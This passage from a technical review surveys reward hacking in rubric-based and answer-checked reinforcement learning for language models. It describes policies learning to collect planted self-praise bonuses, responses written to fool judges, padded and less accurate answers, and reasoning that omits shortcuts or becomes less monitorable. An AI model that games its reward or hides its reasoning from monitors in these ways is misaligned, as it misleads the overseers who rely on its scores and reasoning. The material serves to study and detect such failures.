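When GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, disagrees with the panel on a criterion, either could be wrong. The panel members' decisions agreed with those of medical and scientific experts at macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored within that range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, scored 76.3 and 74.5. The difference between the two judges is well supported. Another limitation is that each configuration had only one training run.

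### Biases planted on purpose

Nobody can observe the true quality of a response in an ordinary training run, so it is hard to tell when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the bias in the reward is known. One judge scores the response against the rubric. A second judge checks for a particular feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if the feature is present. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

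The experiments tested four features on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for healthcare. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. The policy tended to find a bonus sooner if the feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones, because training on the rubric also reinforced the feature. In the other two combinations, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find.

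Hacking sometimes left a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, the model trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. Some tests did not reveal the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, a model that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following data scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluator shares some of the preferences that the hacked models exploit.

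Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking by comparing early and late responses in the training logs, without seeing how the reward splits into its two parts. It detected hacking in all six hacked runs, and its best version's estimate of when hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. The agent does not correct the hacking it finds. The comparison included only hacked runs, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

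### Reducing the judge's mistakes

The simplest remedy is to use a better judge, which removed the upward trend in wrong credits in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. But a better judge can also make hacking harder to see. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes experiments in which policies hacked judges that do not reason, regardless of the judges' size. When the training judge did reason, the policy's responses also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure true quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples also doesn't determine how well it trains a policy. The survey mentions a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but produced better policies.

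Another remedy is to leave fewer criteria to the judge. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, applied it to questions about images. A program checks the criteria it can, such as whether the response gives the right time on a clock. For these, a language model only copies the value from the response, and the program compares it with the target. A judge model assesses the remaining criteria. Neither model receives the image, and the model that copies the value does not receive the target.

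Hiding this information matters because a model that can see the correct answer may credit a response that never gives it, even one that is nearly empty. Yu and colleagues tested a milder version of this, along with other kinds of bad response, by constructing 250 examples of each and counting how often the reward model wrongly gave credit.

| Type of response | Full method | Without the checking program | With targets visible |
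|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning but no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in all three versions, so a developer who tested only those would have had no reason to prefer the full method. The improvement is modest, and nearly a fifth of the responses written to fool the judge still did.

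The method also sets a response's whole reward to 0 if it clearly fails an essential criterion. In the bicarbonate example, response B would get no credit for its calculation. But if all eight responses in a group get the dose wrong, they all receive 0 and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whereas a weighted sum would still have ranked them.

Across 15 benchmarks, the full method averaged between 0.8 and 1.7 points more than RLVR, depending on the training data. With the best of the three training datasets, its average rose from 73.5 before training to 78.2. The comparison was with RLVR, not an ordinary rubric reward, so these gains do not show how much the safeguards contributed.

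*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) combines programs and judges in a similar way to evaluate assistants that operate a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares each action that changes the phone's state with a reference list. It requires exact matches for details such as identifiers, uses a rubric for the text of messages, and includes checks against hacking. On 450 human-labelled runs, a language model working alone had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half of the runs it approved were failures. The combined verifier had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95, compared with a recall of 0.83 for the language model alone.

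When a better reward is too expensive, a developer can stop training before the policy gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They sample responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's reward never indicated that training should stop.

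### When the rubric itself leaves something out

Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would ignore anything the rubric did not mention. To look for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses from the original model with those from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained policy did worse.

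| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training raised the rubric score but lowered the overall rating, so Skalse and colleagues would call the two a hackable pair. One formal result on Goodhart's law also concerns this situation, in which a proxy omits features that matter to the designer.

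The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. About 90.2% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% concerns errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than every way the answer could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward containing something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those on errors or unwanted content. Disclaimers increased the most. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

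As responses to a prompt met more of these content criteria, they also tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met. This suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause.

The ratings without rubrics are not a neutral measure of quality either, because the judges had instructions to score conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. A patient or doctor who cared more about completeness might prefer some of the longer responses. But the lower score for factual correctness is hard to explain as a matter of taste.

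A stronger judge reduced this problem but did not solve it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall quality of medical responses fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the best case, science with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model.

HealthBench scores revealed the weak judge's wrong credits, but they are not well suited to detecting this failure, because about 76% of the weight in the benchmark's own rubrics also rewards content. The medical policy trained with the stronger judge improved steadily on HealthBench, but judges without rubrics rated its responses to the same prompts slightly lower overall than the original model's (4.41 against 4.64), a decline that came from the training rubrics.

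Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the balance of the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or revising the criteria during training as new faults appear, but they did not test any of these changes. The nearest evidence comes from Gunjal and colleagues, who removed the pitfalls from their rubrics and found that the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric struggles to anticipate the mistakes a policy will make, which would favour revising the criteria during training. But they too measured the effect with HealthBench, which might not have registered an improvement in conciseness or relevance.

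## Reasoning that the reward does not score

A model's reasoning before its final answer can run to thousands of words. An answer checker scores only the final answer, but the resulting update changes the probability of every word in the reasoning.

### One advantage for the whole response

The policy writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum with one term per token. GRPO multiplies the whole sum by the response's advantage A,

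A × [log π(y₁ | q) + log π(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log π(y_T | q, y₁ … y_{T−1})]

and moves the parameters to increase the result. Here q is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the response, and π is the policy. This is why every token in a response gets the same credit.

Suppose the prompt asks for 12 × 17, and only responses A and B in a group of eight end with the right answer.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
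|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Step 2 | 12 × 7 = 84 | 12 × 7 = 74 | 12 × 7 = 84 |
| Step 3 | 120 + 84 = 204 | 120 + 74 = 204 | 120 + 84 = 214 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Response B loses 10 in the second step and gains 10 in the third, so its errors cancel. The update gives its incorrect product the same weight as the correct one in A. C's second step is correct, but the update lowers its probability because of the error that follows. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that outcome rewards do not show which step caused success or failure. A process reward, which scores each step, would distinguish A from B, but the same text warns that such rewards are harder to collect and easier to hack if badly specified.

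Real responses contain errors like B's. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, examined correct answers that Qwen2.5-32B had reached by flawed reasoning. One was to a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, then placed the crossing point away from the origin.

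On average over many groups, outcome rewards make a kind of step more likely if it appears mostly in responses that pass. Their effect on reasoning therefore depends on how much more often sound reasoning passes than unsound reasoning.

### Why outcome rewards can favour sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues turn this comparison into a theorem. Let s be the probability that the policy's reasoning on a prompt is sound, α the probability of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the probability of a right answer after unsound reasoning. The average reward is then

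μ = sα + (1 − s)β

and in a large group with standard deviation σ, the expected advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one, although the reward never depends directly on the reasoning. With s = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the average reward is 0.41 and the expected advantages are about +1.00 and −0.43. About a third of the passing responses (0.14 out of 0.41) contain unsound reasoning, and each of these gets an advantage of +1.20, the same as any other pass. The theorem concerns the average advantage of unsound responses, which is negative because so many of them fail.

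Wen and colleagues call α > β the Logic Prior assumption and base it on the knowledge and logic that a model acquires in pretraining. They concede that the assumption can fail, because a pretrained model may have learned biases or falsehoods that happen to produce right answers. They suspect that this explains the poor readability and mixed languages in the reasoning of R1-Zero, DeepSeek's model trained without worked solutions.

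The theorem also states that s rises with every update. This claim is less certain because all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one prompt can lower s on another. As the paper notes, the theorem gives no guarantee for problems outside the training set.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues ran their experiments in response to a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues. Yue's team measured Pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in K attempts. With one attempt, RLVR-trained models solved more problems than the models they started from, but with enough attempts the original models solved more. Yue's team concluded that RLVR only makes existing reasoning paths more frequent.

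Many of those late successes might be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 uniformly random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. A language model checked each chain of thought three times, and the researchers inspected some of the doubtful cases by hand.

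By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher than the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-32B, at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, whereas the training used mathematics problems with integer answers. A smaller model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain in mathematics at large K, though a similar model did in programming.

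The judge is the obvious weak point, since the rubric judges readily credited content that a response never stated. Wen and colleagues note that their result could also mean the policy learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors. That is less plausible here than in the rubric experiments, because the policy was not rewarded for satisfying the judge.

They also repeated the training run themselves and tracked the share of correct answers that came with sound reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, as the theorem predicts. After 400 steps, the policy answered most of the fully learned training questions correctly almost every time, but the median share of sound reasoning among those answers was only about 0.7. Groups in which every response passes produce no update, so a reward based on answers alone cannot correct the flawed reasoning that remains.

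Some of those flaws may matter little. Fresh copies of the original model did better on new problems when they were trained to imitate reasoning from later in the run, even if the judge had found errors in that reasoning.

### When a shortcut earns as much

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, argue that outcome rewards push models away from sound reasoning. They distinguish two features of a prompt. The causal feature C is the logic needed to derive the answer. The shortcut S is a pattern that goes with the right answer only in the training data, such as particular variable names or the length of a sentence. Their theorem needs two assumptions:

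- On the training data, R ⟂ C | S, meaning that once S is known, C gives no further information about the reward R.
- S is much easier to learn than C.

From these they infer that a policy can earn its training reward from S alone and that optimisation will tend to find this solution because it is easier. They then derive a bound for problems unlike those in training:

expected loss ≥ (1 − η) × δ

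η is the share of the space of problems, grouped by the logic they require, on which the shortcut still works, and δ is a minimum for the average loss on the rest. If η = 0.8 and δ = 0.9, the expected loss is at least 0.18. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, so adding more problems of the same kind cannot lower the bound.

The bound depends on the assumption that the model answers from S alone, and such a model will naturally fail where S misleads. The earlier theorem shows that a shortcut solution exists and gives a reason to expect optimisation to favour it, but does not prove that training finds it.

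Chen and colleagues disagree with Wen and colleagues because they make different assumptions about α and β, the probabilities that sound and unsound reasoning pass. Chen and colleagues assume that a shortcut earns full reward on the training problems, so unsound reasoning passes as often as sound reasoning (β = α). Both then have an expected advantage of zero, and training can favour the shortcut because it is easier to learn. Wen and colleagues assume that α > β, which favours sound reasoning. Neither assumption holds for all data. A pure guess passes 25% of the time on a four-option multiple-choice question, but rarely on a hard problem with a long numerical answer. A training set in which one surface pattern always gives the answer would satisfy Chen and colleagues' assumption.

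To test their account, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite 472 mathematics problems under changed rules, such as doing addition before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. They compared models trained with outcome supervision to models trained with process supervision.

| Model | Outcome, usual rules | Outcome, changed rules | Process, usual rules | Process, changed rules |
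|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0% | 38.1% | 69.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2% | 43.6% | 81.1% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.4% | 22.0% | 47.8% | 36.8% |

Outcome-trained and process-trained models had similar accuracy under the usual rules, but the outcome-trained models lost far more accuracy when the rules changed. They often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. Another test used simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, with prompts that changed a rule, such as making a plus sign stand for multiplication. In the outcome-trained models, the classifiers could identify the printed symbol almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the operation it stood for. In the process-trained models, they could identify the operation from the deeper layers. This test was run only once on each model.

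The "shortcut" in these experiments is ordinary arithmetic, which the models learned in pretraining and which is sound on ordinary problems. The comparison also includes no results from before either kind of training, so it cannot show that outcome rewards made any model worse. It does support the claim that scoring individual steps helps a model follow an unfamiliar rule. The results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who tested their model on problems that follow the usual rules.

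### Answers that do not depend on the reasoning

α and β are also equal if the reasoning has no influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting a chain of thought short at each token and forcing the model to answer. If the final answer is already as likely after the first few words as after the full chain, the model had in effect settled on it before reasoning. Their measure of causal importance averages the difference over all the cuts and is close to zero in that case.

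Training Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. It measures whether a second model can get the same answer from the reasoning, with and without the original question, after any explicit statement of the answer is removed. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well.

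These are small models without earlier training in long reasoning, and many of the tasks evidently did not require it. A frontier model working on a difficult proof benefits more from its chain of thought. Still, on tasks where the reasoning had low causal importance, outcome rewards could hardly improve it, because better reasoning would not have raised the reward.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies: a little supervised training on good reasoning before RLVR, and an extra reward for causal importance and sufficiency. Training with the extra reward matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, but the reward then no longer ignores the reasoning, and that loss matters to people who read the reasoning to see what a model is doing.

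### Honesty without a reward for it

Suppose a model recalls the answer to a well-known problem. In one response, it writes out a derivation that played no part in producing the answer, and in another, it says that the answer came from memory. An answer checker gives both responses a reward of 1, so it creates no direct incentive for or against an honest account of the reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states that outcome-based training "applies no pressure to the CoT", in contrast to training that also rewards shorter reasoning.

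A reward on the output alone can still alter the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways this can happen. What the model learns about writing outputs may generalise to its reasoning, and some styles of reasoning may make rewarded outputs more likely, so training reinforces those styles too. The paper studied rewards for outputs that look safe. There is much less reason to expect these effects with a checker that compares numbers, since whether a number is right doesn't depend on how innocent the text around it looks.

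In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) treat a reward on the output as shaping the computation that produces the answer, and a reward on the reasoning as shaping its wording. They predict that the reasoning stops reflecting the computation when the wording that earns the most reward cannot describe the computation that earns the most reward. Their experiments in two environments matched this prediction. They assume that a model's reasoning is transparent before training, and defend this as a pattern observed in current models.

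### What researchers have measured

Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can tell from it what influenced the model's behaviour. In 2025 the evidence was fairly reassuring. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) found in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning of several frontier models was easy to follow and contained most of what a reader needed to reach the same output. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the frontier scale of the time, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

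Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small models during training that rewarded only accuracy and format. They added hints to test questions and had another model judge from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their monitorability score multiplies the share of influenced answers that this monitor correctly identified by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score later fell by 0.04. Training on a mixture that included instruction-following tasks raised it by 0.15 early and another 0.09 later. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring higher monitorability. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, not to a stronger dependence of answers on reasoning.

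*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model's reasoning mostly omits its use of shortcuts. This is consistent with an outcome reward giving the model no direct incentive to mention or omit them, since it does not score the reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". OpenAI says that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

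The *Safety overview* gives no cause for the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that runs the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts in that report worried mainly about the precedent for later models and did not necessarily blame the design for Astra's decline. Because Astra's architecture is new and its training rewards are undisclosed, its decline cannot show how outcome rewards affect the honesty of reasoning. But it does mean that the earlier finding of no material decrease can't be assumed to hold for newer models.

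## Rewards on text written as a decision process

Applying the theorems on reward hacking and power-seeking to a model that writes text requires defining its states and actions. More than one definition is reasonable, and some results depend on which is used.

### Markov decision processes and visit counts

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the standard definition of a Markov decision process (MDP). It has these parts:

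- a set of states and a set of actions
- a probability distribution over starting states
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state and depends only on the current state and action
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward received t steps later by γᵗ

The return of one run is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the value J(π) of a policy π is its average return. The visit count F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted in the same way. The value is then

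J(π) = Σ F(s, a) × R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a cleaning robot earns 1 for each day it mops the floor. If it mops every day forever, the visit count of mopping is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, and so does the value. If someone switches the robot off after the first day, both are 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) multiplies visit counts by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1, and calls the result an occupancy measure.

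The policy affects the value only through its visit counts, and the value is linear in those counts. Skalse and colleagues' theorem about hackable pairs depends on this linearity.

### One choice, a tree of tokens, or an agent

The simplest description of a model answering a question is a contextual bandit, named after slot machines. The prompt is the context, and each possible response is an arm. The model pulls one arm, receives one reward, and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this view needs no state space or transition function.

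The same process is also an MDP in which every token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far, and the transition as appending the new token. These states form a tree, because only one sequence of choices leads to each. The policy can never return to an earlier state, and two responses never share a state after they diverge.

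An agent that uses tools needs a third description, and *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models it as a partially observable MDP, in which the model sees only part of the state of an outside environment. The paper distinguishes text, which leaves the environment unchanged, from actions that can query or modify it.

| | Contextual bandit | Token tree | Agent episode |
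|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far | The environment, such as the files of a software project |
| Action | A whole response | One token | A piece of text or a tool call |
| Effect of an action | Ends the episode | Lengthens the text | Can change the environment |
| Reward | The verifier's score | 0 until the response ends, then the verifier's score | A score for the outcome, sometimes with scores for steps along the way |

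In the bandit, the expected reward on a prompt x is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

where the sum runs over all responses y. The token tree gives the same result. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, as *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes it. Without discounting, the visit count of the final step of a response is exactly that probability, since the policy gets there once or not at all. Every other step has a reward of 0 and drops out of the sum.

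Suppose the prompt again asks for 12 × 17, and the policy first chooses between writing out the steps and guessing. For simplicity, each choice is a single token.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, then 204 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 1 |
| Steps, then 214 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Guess, then 204 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 1 |
| Guess, then 214 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0 |

Both views give an expected reward of 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. With a 0/1 reward, this is also the probability that the verifier accepts the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines accuracy as the undiscounted return.

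Discounting makes little difference here. To shorten the reasoning, Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ for each reasoning token. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 1,000 reasoning tokens would earn 0.37. The token count depends only on the text of the response, so the discounted reward is still a text reward and fits the same sum.

The bandit and the tree do differ in how a training method can assign credit. In the example, the policy's expected reward rises from 0.62 to 0.9 once it chooses to write out the steps. A method that estimates the value of each state could reinforce that choice even in a response that ends with 214, whereas GRPO lowers the probability of the whole response. Rafailov and colleagues point out that earlier training on human preferences mixed the two views, because the reward model scored whole responses while PPO estimated values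 token by token.

### When the environment is part of the state

Suppose the model is repairing the leap-year function in a real project. It edits a file, runs the tests, reads the output and edits again. Different sequences of edits can produce identical files, so the states no longer form a tree, and the model can return to an earlier state. If the model also searches the web, the same query may return different pages on different days. The expected reward is then a sum over whole histories, each weighted by the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's.

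Researchers define the steps, states and rewards of such an episode in different ways. In *Agent-R1* (2025), each round of interaction is one transition. *Let It Flow* (2025) treats everything up to the next tool call, or the end of the task, as a single action, because most tokens have no effect outside the model. Its state is the interaction history. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), the reward depends on the instruction and the state of the environment. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) defines a reward for every step but trains only on the final reward.

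The boundary between text and environment is less sharp than in the table. *AgentGym-RL* assumes that transitions are deterministic. If every episode also starts from the same state, the model's outputs determine what happens, and the reward is again a function of the prompt and what the model wrote. The sum over responses still holds, but the reward function now includes the effects of those outputs on the files, possibly even on the tests.

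Some results depend on which description is used. For example, training can put a KL penalty on the policy's choice of actions, or it can limit how far the policy's visit counts move from the reference model's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) states that the two approaches are equivalent when training is a contextual bandit, and predicts that they will differ for multi-turn conversations and tool use. In the bandit, a visit count is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the response. In an agent episode, a slightly higher probability of one command, such as deleting a directory, can change most of the states that follow.

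### Whether GRPO is imitation

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) call the token tree a degenerate MDP. They object to the assumptions that a state consists only of the actions taken so far and that training spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. They argue that together these assumptions turn a sequential decision problem into a contextual bandit, and GRPO into a form of filtered imitation.

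In filtered imitation, which is older than GRPO, the model writes several responses, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the model is trained to make the rest more likely, as it would be with human-written examples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several methods that follow this pattern, including STaR and ReST.

The derivation starts from the GRPO objective and simplifies it:

1. Drop the KL penalty, on the grounds that other work found it had little effect.
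2. Assume that no update is large enough to trigger clipping.
3. Take the advantage outside the sum over tokens, since it is the same for every token in a response.
4. With a 0/1 reward, only two advantages remain in each group, A₊ for passing responses and A₋ for failing ones.

For one group, and leaving aside a correction for small differences between the current policy and the one that wrote the responses, the update is then proportional to

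A₊ × Σ ∇ log π(passing responses) + A₋ × Σ ∇ log π(failing responses)

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes a response more likely. The passing term is imitation of the model's own successes. Since A₋ is negative, the failing term pushes the model away from its failures, which ordinary filtered imitation does not do.

Samineni and colleagues tested versions of filtered imitation that use constant weights in place of A₊ and A₋. They ran the tests on GSM8K and Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The accuracies of two Qwen2.5 models follow.

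| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO | 55.9% | 37.7% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.2% | 42.4% | 76.9% | 70.8% |
| Imitate passes only | 51.7% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Avoid failures only | 55.3% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| Do both | 55.7% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

The methods differ so little on GSM8K that even training that only discouraged wrong answers did about as well as GRPO, so similar scores there are weak evidence that the methods are equivalent. On Countdown, training the larger model only to imitate correct answers left it 18 points behind GRPO, and also training on wrong answers reduced the gap to about 6. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were tested only on GSM8K, where GRPO, PPO and the combined method scored within two points of each other.

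Although it is described as imitation, the combined method also keeps several parts of GRPO. It samples from the current policy, corrects and clips the updates, and skips groups in which every response passes or every response fails. Models trained with the two methods can still perform differently on other tasks when their accuracy on the training task is equal. Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 40.8% on MATH-500, a harder test than GSM8K. After training on GSM8K, it scored 34.0% with GRPO and 49.4% with the combined method.

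### What this implies about incentives

The argument shows that answer-checked training needs no environment outside the text and that GRPO does not identify which tokens helped, but it does not show that the policy has no incentive to exploit the verifier. Suppose 40% of a policy's responses are correct, 10% are wrong but accepted, and 50% are rejected. A model that perfectly imitated the accepted responses would be correct 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, doubling the rate of accepted errors. Imitating human examples would not have this effect, because the verifier would not select them.

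Training a robot can resemble imitation in the same way. With one advantage per episode, the robot's update would also be a weighted sum of the directions that make its past actions more likely. So the resemblance alone cannot exempt language models from a theorem that applies to robots. The token tree may be degenerate, but it is still an MDP, and a maximum response length makes it finite. A theorem about all finite MDPs therefore covers it if the theorem's other conditions hold. For the power-seeking theorems, this requires checking whether some prefixes leave more options open than others.

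Samineni and colleagues also identify an incentive that comes from how GRPO handles length rather than from the reward. In its original form, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so long failures are discouraged less per token than short ones. A failing response with an advantage of −0.58 gets −0.0029 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only −0.0006 if it has 1,000. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on Countdown, the average length of its wrong responses fell at first and then grew substantially with both GRPO and the combined method, but not with imitation of passes alone. A theorem about the reward function alone would miss this effect, since the verifier gives short and long failures the same score.

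The choice of state can matter for learning even when the goal stays the same. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles, using either its previous moves or the current position as the state. Using the current position raised success from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku and from 2.5% to 76.1% on the box-pushing game Sokoban. Part of the advantage is that a separate component supplied the position, so the model no longer had to work it out from its own moves. The result concerns how easily training finds a good policy, not which policies the reward favours.

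### What the true reward is about

A theorem about reward hacking compares the proxy with a true reward, and "true reward" can mean at least three things here. In the earlier question about sodium bicarbonate, the designer might want the response to give the right dose, the reasoning to be medically valid, or the patient to recover. A response can meet one of these goals and miss another. For example, a model might reach the right dose through two errors that cancel, or reason perfectly from a mistyped laboratory value.

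If the true reward is the correctness of the answer, then both it and the proxy are functions of the prompt and the response. They are therefore reward functions on the same bandit or token tree, which satisfies Skalse and colleagues' assumption that the two rewards being compared share one environment.

Validity of reasoning also fits this setting if it means that each written step follows from the ones before, since a reader can judge that from the text. But a designer may want the written reasoning to be what produced the answer, and that depends on the computation inside the model. Any reward that is a function of the response must give the same score to a derivation that produced the answer and an identical one added to a recalled answer, so a theorem about pairs of text rewards does not apply to this goal.

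The benefit to the user depends on events after the response ends. It can still become a text reward if one averages over those events:

u(x, y) = the average benefit to the user, given prompt x and response y

Skalse and colleagues take the same step when they average a reward over possible next states so that it depends only on the current state and action. This works if the benefit of a response does not depend on what the policy writes elsewhere. Directions along a quiet road help one driver, but if the policy gives them to every driver in town, the road gets busy, so the value of the directions depends on how often the policy gives them. Total benefit is then no longer a sum of probabilities times fixed rewards, and a proof that relies on that linearity fails.

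In an agent episode, the state already includes some facts about the world, such as whether a project's test files are intact, so a true reward can refer to them directly. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle prohibit every form of tampering if the state captured the effects.

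## The hackability theorem applied to text rewards

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues describes when raising one reward can lower another. Applied to text, it implies that a verifier with even one error is almost always hackable. Some verifiers with no errors are hackable too, though the theorem does not imply that training will exploit hackable verifiers.

### The definition and the theorem

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

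J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the average of one reward and lowers the average of the other. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable. Unhackable rewards can still have ties, where switching policies changes the average of one reward but not the other.

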